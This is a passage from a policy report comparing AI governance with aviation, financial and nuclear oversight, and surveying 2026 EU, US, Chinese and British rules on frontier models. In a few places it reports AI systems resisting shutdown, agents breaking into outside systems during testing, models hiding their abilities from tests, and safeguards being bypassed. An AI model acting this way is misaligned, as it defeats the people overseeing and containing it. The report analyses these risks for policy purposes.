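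A good audit result shows that a regulator has the means to do its job, but not that it does the job well. The Air Current reports that ICAO's audit of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found no significant safety concern at a time when American lawmakers were questioning the agency's oversight of Boeing. The FAA had approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and other countries had largely relied on that approval. The plane's flawed flight-control software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Mutual recognition saves dozens of governments from repeating the same checks, but it also spreads one regulator's mistakes to the others.

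### Losing access to the market

The United States added its own penalty in 1992. When a foreign airline applies to fly there, the Department of Transportation asks the FAA whether the airline's home regulator can supervise it properly. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013) puts countries that meet ICAO's standards for safety oversight in Category 1 and those that do not in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing American routes, but they can't add new ones or sell seats through a shared flight code with an American partner. The restriction hurts well-run airlines along with badly run ones, which gives the well-run ones a reason to press their government for better oversight.

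The European Union can restrict individual airlines or all the airlines from a country. Since 2006 the European Commission has published a list of airlines that may not fly to the EU, or may do so only under certain conditions. In 2007 it banned every Indonesian airline after several crashes. It made the first exceptions in 2009 and lifted the last bans in 2018.

Thailand's case shows how the audits and restrictions work together. ICAO's auditors visited in January 2015, and Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand* says the country reportedly satisfied only 21 of 100 criteria, with problems in areas such as personnel licensing and training. In March, Japan and South Korea began refusing new flights by Thai airlines. ICAO published its safety concern in June, and the FAA downgraded Thailand to Category 2 in December. Thai Airways had already dropped its Los Angeles route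 in October, so the downgrade mainly blocked future business. The EU reviewed Thai airlines but did not ban them.

The Thai government replaced its aviation department with a new authority, brought in foreign advisers and re-examined the airlines that flew abroad. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017. The FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025, more than nine years after the downgrade. The pressure was strong enough to make a country that depends on tourism rebuild its regulator, but it worked much too slowly for an emergency.

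FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) reports that 90% of the countries with a rating had reached Category 1, and calls this "broad evidence" of success. The evidence is weak because the FAA rates only countries whose airlines serve the American market or want to, and those countries have the most reason to comply. The figure also doesn't show how many would have improved anyway.

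### Why did flying become safer?

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack had fallen nearly 40-fold worldwide, from one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Safety is hard to judge from a single year because one large crash can change the figures. ICAO counted 72 deaths on scheduled commercial flights in 2023 and 296 in 2024.

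The risk had been roughly halving every decade long before ICAO's audits began. Jet engines were more reliable than the piston engines they replaced. From the 1970s, new instruments warned pilots when they were about to fly into the ground, and later instruments warned of other aircraft. Simulators let crews practise emergencies, and airlines taught junior officers to challenge a captain's mistakes. Manufacturers, airlines and a few national regulators developed most of these improvements, and ICAO helped spread several by writing them into its standards. The risk fell faster in the decade after 2007, when the audits were well established, but so much else changed that we can't tell from the timing how much the audits contributed. Barnett and Reig Torra also found that flying was still more than 30 times as dangerous in the least safe group of countries as in the safest, although nearly all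 of these countries belong to ICAO.

### A task force without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes the international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has no treaty behind it and even less legal authority than ICAO. Ministers set it up in 1989 as a temporary forum, and FATF's *Mandate* (2019) made it open-ended. It has only 40 members, including two regional organisations, and they decide by consensus. But more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, most of them through regional bodies.

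In FATF reviews, experts from other countries examine each state's laws and judge whether they work, for example whether banks report suspicious payments and whether prosecutors act on the reports. A state with poor results usually gets a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, the reviewers draw up an action plan, the state's government makes a high-level political commitment to complete it, and FATF puts the state on its "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring.

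Côte d'Ivoire joined the grey list in October 2024. Its plan covered bank supervision, information on who owns companies, and prosecutions. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), FATF decided in June 2026 that the country had substantially completed the plan, sent a team to check, and took Côte d'Ivoire off the list on 30 October. FATF also has a "black list" of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. It asks governments to apply countermeasures against the first two and extra checks to business with Myanmar.

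### What does grey-listing cost?

Banks may stop doing business with a grey-listed country even though the listing does not oblige them to. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) notes that grey-listing does not even require American banks to run extra checks on every customer with a connection to the country. But banks fear penalties from their own regulators, and closer scrutiny costs money, so a bank may find it cheaper to leave a small country that brings in little profit.

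The best-known estimate of the damage comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It uses quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which had been on the list. Countries often have other troubles when they are listed, so the study had to separate the effect of listing from other influences on capital flows. A statistical procedure selected, from 2,842 variables such as interest rates, commodity prices and credit ratings, those that best predicted either capital inflows or grey-listing. With those held constant, listing reduced inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.6% to 10.5%.

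That estimate is less solid than its wide use suggests. It covers three quarters on either side of the announcement, and when Kida and Paetzold narrowed this to one quarter, the effect fell to 4.8%. Periods of grey-listing made up only about 0.7% of their observations. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a newer study for the Inter-American Development Bank, finds a fall of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. It tries to exclude what banks did in anticipation, so the two papers do not measure quite the same thing. In a country that produces $10 billion a quarter, the older estimate means a loss of $760 million and the newer one $130–260 million. Even the smaller loss would worry a finance minister. After a country leaves the list, only 40% to 70% of the effect reverses, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

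The threat makes governments change their laws. By October 2024 FATF had publicly named 112 jurisdictions, and 85 of them had made the required reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence agency. Lagarda and Verastegui say explicitly that their findings do not show whether criminals launder less money as a result. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money that passed through the financial system.

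Poorer states complain that they bear most of this pressure under rules that richer ones wrote. In February 2025 more than half of the countries on the grey list were in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025). The United States has never been on it. FATF gave it the lowest possible rating for transparency of company ownership in 2016, but its other results were good enough to avoid listing. Poorer states do also perform worse. FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84% of assessed results in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. But those countries can least afford trained investigators, and their banks bring in too little business for foreign partners to make much effort to keep them as customers.

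FATF (2024) changed its criteria in response. It now gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with large financial sectors, and will normally leave the least developed countries alone unless they pose a significant risk. It expects this to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round of reviews. Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) names 22 jurisdictions on the list in February 2026. Later changes left 18, only four of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Most of that shift came from African countries completing their plans, so it is too early to credit the new criteria.

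### What made these systems work?

Countries had an unusually strong common interest in aviation safety from the start. A crash can kill passengers of many nationalities and frighten customers away from competing airlines, so almost nobody gains from another country's unsafe aircraft. The common interest is weaker in finance because some governments earn money by attracting deposits without asking where they came from, which helps to explain why FATF has relied so heavily on its lists.

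Aviation regulators can learn from many accidents and near misses that kill few people or none. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), investigators look for causes and do not assign blame. Most regulators don't punish pilots who report honest mistakes, though they do punish gross negligence. Engineers can often find a remedy and then check later accident figures to see whether it worked. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, has no comparable measure because nobody can reliably count laundered money. Its reviewers instead judge laws, prosecutions and procedures, which a government can improve on paper without catching many more criminals.

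Both systems depend on markets that outsiders badly want to enter. As with the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, exclusion hurts the outsider far more than those who impose it, and the United States or the EU can act without waiting for every other state to agree. This pressure has little effect on North Korea, which has faced FATF countermeasures since 2011 but had few foreign banking ties to lose. Some researchers now propose certifying national AI regulators in a similar way, but this would work only on countries that want something that countries with certified regulators can withhold.

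The aviation system could also tolerate delay. For nearly three years, ICAO's members knew that Thailand's oversight was seriously deficient while Thai airlines kept carrying passengers. The worst likely result was the loss of one or two full aircraft, which would have been terrible, but the rest of the industry would have learned from it.

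## How far can these historical comparisons be trusted?

Delay may have worse consequences with AI than with aviation, so a proposal to copy ICAO needs a better basis than the fact that both industries are global, technical and dangerous.

An argument from analogy starts with a case whose outcome we know, finds features that a new case shares with it, and predicts a similar outcome. The philosopher Mary Hesse held that such a prediction requires the shared features to have a causal connection with the outcome in the known case, and that there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection holds in the new one. Paul Bartha's dissertation, *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences*, takes her conditions as its starting point.

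Many comparisons between AI and the bomb fail this test. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics. Similar consequences would explain why governments might want to control AI, but inspectors can account for plutonium because of its physics. A comparison between AI and banking can pass the test even though the two look nothing alike, because in both a fixed threshold creates an incentive to split up activity. Criminals split large payments to stay below the sum that banks must report, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning that developers could split a training run among several cloud providers to stay below a threshold.

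Analogies can also be useful without predicting anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes using them to suggest ideas from using them to justify conclusions, and Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, similarly distinguishes conceptual from predictive analogies. A loose comparison may suggest a good institution, but the case for building it has to rest on other evidence.

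### Testing the nuclear comparison

The most important difference is that nuclear weapons need scarce material, while AI models are software that can be copied. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, calls it luck that nuclear weapons need rare substances, refined at great expense in plants with no other use. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which anyone who has it can copy. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, compares published weights to encryption software, whose export the United States tried and failed to restrict in the 1990s. Governments have other precedents for controlling knowledge and code. American law treats information on nuclear bomb design as secret by default, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group that added "intrusion software" to its list in 2013.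 But Soviet spies still stole bomb secrets, and intrusion software is as easy to copy as an AI model.

Control is much more practical before a model exists. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, and Gomes notes that their supply essentially depends on Nvidia to design them and the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. Governments can count chips and refuse to sell them, much as they do with enrichment equipment. The likeness is only partial, since chips give off no radiation that could help inspectors find them. They are also smuggled. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips. Chips matter less once a developer has released a model, because changing it can be very cheap. In 2024 researchers undermined the safeguards of a commercial model with ten training examples, at a cost of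 less than $0.20.

Private ownership makes AI easier to control within a country but complicates international promises. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* argues that nuclear technology was easier to regulate because states developed it. But governments find it easier to restrain a company than to disarm themselves, as the American order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. International promises are harder because a government has to answer for companies that may know more about the technology than its officials do. Any domestic advantage will shrink if armed forces come to depend on the companies' models.

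A bomb in storage rarely harms anyone, so nuclear rules mostly concern who has one. AI systems can do harm while their developers are still testing them, as OpenAI's agents did on a small scale at Hugging Face. International rules would have to reach into laboratories before there was a product to inspect, which is harder to ask of states. But unlike a bomb, which protects its owner, an AI system that escapes control may harm its owner first. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to be careful, as it does with aircraft, but many governments don't yet believe it.

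Progress in AI is also harder to see. Atmospheric nuclear tests scattered particles that other countries could collect, but Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, notes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors would know where to go, but judging what they found there would be harder. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people they inspect, but can't assess an AI's abilities without being as capable as the AI. This is too strong for ordinary tests, since a chess arbiter does not have to play as well as the players, but it is a fair worry about a model that can detect a test and hide its abilities.

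Hidden progress also weakens public pressure for control. A 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika published in Russian, argues that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. That may matter less than it seems, because the Baruch Plan failed even after Hiroshima.

The essay also contrasts the limited uses of nuclear technology with AI's spread into almost every industry. Nuclear plants can also serve both civilian and military purposes, but reactor fuel itself can't explode, whereas the same AI model can find a software flaw for an engineer who wants to repair it or a criminal who wants to exploit it. Rules for AI in general would therefore meet far more resistance than nuclear rules did. But rules for the few largest training runs would affect only a handful of companies, and the chips again make control more practical. Biology is probably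 a better comparison for dual use, because the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons.

Rapid technical change makes every kind of control harder. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima and the NPT took effect 13 years after that, but the basic physics of the bomb stayed the same throughout. Gomes cites Stanford University figures showing that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI system, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. A treaty's compute threshold could be out of date before enough countries had ratified it. The Montreal Protocol is a more useful precedent here than the NPT because its members can tighten limits without a new ratification.

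### Critics and defenders

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London research institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) rejected an IAEA for AI on two of these grounds. They argued that bombs need special materials that leave detectable traces, while AI is general-purpose software that would be difficult or impossible to contain. They preferred staged releases and audits, like those of the US Food and Drug Administration, and an international scientific panel like the one on climate change. They also suggested building on the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises its rules on radio.

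Their objection is strong for models already in circulation but much weaker for training, which they accept can require supercomputers. The alternatives also have limits. The UN's scientific panel on AI can't compel anyone, and the American drug regulator controls only what people may sell in the United States. Afina and Lewis added that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI. Since then, AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown. This is some evidence about one pathway, but it does little to show how likely a catastrophe is.

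*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) gives the most systematic reply to such criticism. Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works, then followed up their references. She kept 43 works that used nuclear history, theory or institutions to make recommendations about AI. They concern the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Researchers are fairly optimistic about borrowing domestic safety rules. They are much more cautious about an "IAEA for AI", and most of those who analyse the idea stress its limits.

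Hatz argues that critics overlook three uses of the nuclear comparison that do not require AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely. First, it supplies concepts such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposed form of deterrence in which rivals refrain from seeking dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. Second, it supplies warnings. Toby Ord, for example, concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that developers should not postpone safety research in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead. Third, the ambitious 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy make it easier to discuss equally ambitious plans for AI today.

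She is right about concepts and ambition, because these only suggest ideas, but warnings are predictions. The Baruch Plan's failure is a warning for AI only if whatever caused it is likely to happen again. Her method also favoured people who expected to learn something from the comparison, since she left out works that made no recommendations or did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory. Her review is therefore a good guide to how researchers use nuclear history, but not to whether their lessons are correct.

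Other defenders make weaker claims for the comparison. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relies on nuclear precedents partly because people in AI already understand deterrence, and openly puts clarity ahead of precision. These are good reasons to use the comparison in an explanation, but poor reasons to expect a similar treaty to work. In War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons finds it useful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president who can order a nuclear launch or a chief executive who can release a model. Mauricio Baker, whose argument Hatz also reviews, addresses institutions more directly. He thinks preparation could reduce the problems of checking compliance with an AI treaty to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. His claim depends on work that governments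 have yet to do, but they could find out whether it is true.

### Few cases, famous cases and survivors

Even a comparison that focuses on the right causes rests on very few cases. Adding biology, chemistry, ozone, aviation and finance to the nuclear record helps, but these fields differ in cost, politics, technology and timing all at once. With so few cases, a researcher can usually find several explanations that fit them all.

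People also tend to study the cases they have heard of. Proposals for new institutions cite the IAEA and the Montreal Protocol far more often than the failed attempts to stop file sharing or recreational drugs, which makes regulation look easier than it is. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that the public remembers dangerous new weapons and failures of arms control but mostly forgets the weapons that nobody built, and so underestimates how often states hold back. These two biases have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger.

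The hardest problem is that only survivors can study past dangers. Suppose 100 planets each faced a 50% risk of a disaster that left nobody alive. About 50 would have historians afterward, and all of them would report that no such disaster had happened. If the risk had been only 1%, about 99 would have historians, and they would report the same thing. Writers on extinction call this distortion the "anthropic shadow", and how much to correct for it is disputed. With 100 planets of each kind, about two-thirds of the surviving historians would live on the safer ones, so survival would still be some evidence of safety.

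The distortion is strongest for disasters that would leave nobody to describe them. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors, so the absence of one since 1945 is evidence, though it may reflect luck as well as good institutions. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on the *Foreign Affairs* essay, quotes the warning that luck can run out. Near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis help because they show how close the world came to nuclear war.

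### Is useful technology ever restrained?

Pessimists about controlling AI often argue that somebody always builds a useful technology. Sandberg discusses a more careful version, Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability. No delay, however long, could disprove this. The claim that states and companies never hold back is easier to test.

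Maas found many apparent counterexamples. They include abandoned nuclear weapons programmes; radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up; and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, which was never built. In an online comment, Maas said his list had about 160 candidates, many of which still needed analysis. A careful count would probably shorten it considerably, because some of these technologies were unworkable, too expensive or of little military use. Maas attributes only a few cases to real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure.

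The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. It has investigated three. The first is geoengineering, here meaning the use of particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, which might bring benefits worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has blocked even small experiments. The second is nuclear power, which several countries have banned or made very expensive. Korzekwa estimates that this costs some places tens of billions of dollars a year, although the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives only $1–10 billion. The third is deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines, which might have brought forward Covid vaccination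 by more than a month.

These cases show that societies sometimes give up valuable technology. But Korzekwa's main doubt is whether anyone able to pursue these technologies could have profited from doing so. Cooling the planet would benefit billions of people without making any one company rich, and Pfizer would not have earned much more by selling its vaccine a month earlier. AI companies can charge for what they build, so they have a much stronger incentive to build it. Maas adds that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing in the meantime, whereas AI developers can sell each new model.

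The methods that restrained earlier technologies may not work well for AI either. Opposition to nuclear power limited how many plants were built, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. AI developers, however, can learn a great deal inside their own laboratories. Scientific taboos can also be fragile. After the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than 20-fold within two years.

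Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. Training frontier AI meets the first condition for now, but demand for AI is enormous and no single authority controls its development. Sandberg also found that none of the bans he reviewed was completely effective. Korzekwa points out that two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so a rule that stops most plants removes most of the danger. If a single AI system could threaten everyone, a rule that stopped most such systems would not be enough.

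## Which models of AI regulation do governments use now?

The European Union, the United States, China and Britain all let companies train frontier models without asking permission. Most of their rules apply from when a company offers a model to the public, and several have no legal force. Only the EU has a law that is written for dangerous general-purpose models and lets a regulator take one off the market.

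### The European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. Every such company must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Developers can estimate the figure with a simple formula:

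Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold, though it may argue that its model is not that dangerous. The Commission can also designate a smaller model. This matters because the threshold measures the computation used in training rather than the model's abilities.

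Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, guard them against theft and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks providers must address, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

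The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that it can call on a panel of 60 independent experts and has a channel for whistleblowers, but it will probably still depend heavily on what the companies choose to tell it.

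A voluntary code of practice gives companies a standard way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the Act and prove its compliance in some other way.

The EU AI Act is weakest before a model reaches the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can evaluate models before release. However, the Act excludes military and national security uses, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company that kept a powerful model for its own research, with no plan to sell it in Europe, could therefore fall outside the Act altogether.

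### The United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that invites developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order says that nothing in this scheme authorises a mandatory licence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, based only on their cyber abilities. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American AI safety institute, also tests models for help with biological and chemical weapons, but only if the developer agrees. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangers if a major developer declines to take part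 or if 30 days is too short.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence anyway. Its letter told Anthropic that it needed one before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was open to the public. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had told the government it had found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. To comply, the company had to disable both models for everyone. It argued that Amazon's technique had exposed only minor software flaws that rival models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government's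 letter gave outsiders no evidence for judging the claim.

On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the remaining controls. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models.

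Lawyers doubted that the department had the power it used. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the two provisions the department cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered every foreign national. The letter also treated a model's reply to a user's prompt as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The government's best answer is probably that replies can be used for distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the replies to a huge number of questions. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. The official in charge of export controls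 later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require a review (S&P Global, 2026).

The directive made a frontier model unavailable worldwide within hours, which no regulator had done before. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar directive could disrupt work inside a laboratory before release. But a company with enough American staff could have kept training and using the model. Both developers that the government pressed that month wanted a different procedure. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear statute. OpenAI, which had limited its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

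Congress has not passed such a statute. Instead, on 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The controls cover training as well as deployment, and include preventing models from accidentally hacking other systems, so the accord applies earlier in a model's development than most laws do. But it has no official auditor or common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and nobody can enforce it. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

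The binding American rules come from the states. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Unusually, they must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies, and the law gives nobody the power to stop a model. Its definition of an incident mostly requires death or injury, although it includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Hugging Face break-in probably would not have qualified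 under this narrow definition.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for reporting. An earlier version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped the ban. Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

### China and Britain

China's AI rules focus mainly on the content the public sees. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under official guidance from 2024, companies should write at least 2,000 test questions, covering matters such as subversion, discrimination and trade secrets, and get acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. That threshold may be adequate for offensive content, but a model that explained how to make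 a nerve agent one time in ten would be dangerous. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules, and other laws provide for fines.

China's 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public. Extreme risk appears mostly in non-binding guidance, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2025, which warns of loss of control over AI and of AI helping with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Beijing could probably do more than these texts suggest. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. The government could use such informal power to stop an AI laboratory quickly, but foreigners would have no published rule to help them predict or check its decision.

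Britain has no frontier AI statute, although the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models before and after release with the developers' consent. The institute was one of the organizations that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch. It can warn a company that a model is dangerous but can't delay its release, and developers face no penalty for refusing access.

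| Mechanism | What triggers a duty | Who checks | Sanction | When it can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Offering a model in the EU, with more duties above 10^25 FLOP | AI Office | Fines, restriction, withdrawal | Around or after release |
| US testing and accord | The developer's consent | Federal testers, auditors the companies choose | None | Never |
| US export directive | A government letter | Commerce Department | Export penalties | At any stage, but only for foreign nationals |
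| California law | Training above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Emergency office, attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Never |
| Chinese service rules | A public service that could influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension, fines | Before or after public release |
| British testing | The developer's consent | AI Security Institute | None | Never |

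The serious incidents of 2026 happened before release, so a rule that begins at release would have come too late in each case. OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face and Medicare during testing. According to Biometric Update, Anthropic systems were also being tested when they reached other organisations' computers after a configuration error.

### How far do domestic rules reach?

A government with a large market can regulate foreign companies by setting conditions for entry. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version the "Brussels effect". The effect spreads furthest when a company finds it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere than to make separate products. AI companies can easily label content only for European users, but safety testing is harder to limit to one market. If a developer tests a model thoroughly to comply with EU rules, users in Brazil also get a tested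 model.

The American directive instead applied to the producer, Anthropic, over which Washington had authority. Everyone therefore lost access, including people in countries with no say in the decision. Only a government that hosts a leading developer can do this. For now, that gives the United States and China far more direct control than the EU, which can fine a company or close its market but can't enter a laboratory in California without help.

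Market access also gives the EU no leverage over companies willing to stay out of its market. In 2024 Meta withheld its newest multimodal models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. A Chinese laboratory with few European customers would have even less to lose, just as North Korea had little to lose when the FATF blacklisted it, and a military programme has no customers. A model could still harm Europeans without being sold in Europe. Political retaliation may weaken the EU's leverage further. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences.

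### Diversity or common minimum rules?

For most AI rules, it helps that governments take different approaches. Nobody yet knows which works best, and governments can compare the results of California's reports and Europe's fines before copying either. If every country used the same rule, its mistakes would affect them all, much as the mistakes in America's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX affected other countries that relied on it. Countries also have different views on privacy and free speech, and few democracies would accept China's content tests. The main drawback is that companies have to satisfy several regulators at once.

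The argument is much weaker for existential risk, because there might be nobody left to learn from a failed experiment. Strict rules in California would not protect Californians from a careless laboratory elsewhere, and the cost of complying gives developers a reason to move.

American lawmakers are arguing over whether federal AI rules should override state laws. In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft federal law that would have required audits of large developers every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would replace the frontier AI laws of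 California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would also require audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

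Trahan's approach would suit the international problem better than a uniform code, since it sets a minimum and leaves governments free to go further. The minimum could be limited to secure containment during tests, checks for a few dangerous abilities before internal use, prompt incident reports and a legal power to halt a model. Copyright and labelling could remain national matters. Biometric Update describes a narrower proposal by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University. He would require confidential notification, risk assessment and controlled access only where a model has serious cyber abilities and people are foreseeably exposed to them. That would spare small developers and security researchers but miss a model whose main danger was biological.

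Even a short list would require governments to trust one another's tests, and they have not agreed on whether an evaluation in one country should count in another. Aviation regulators can rely on ICAO's minimum standards when deciding whether to accept another country's evaluations, but AI testers have no equivalent yet. The American and British institutes also cannot promise a foreign government that they will see every dangerous model, because a developer can refuse them access.

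## What international bodies and agreements deal with advanced AI now?

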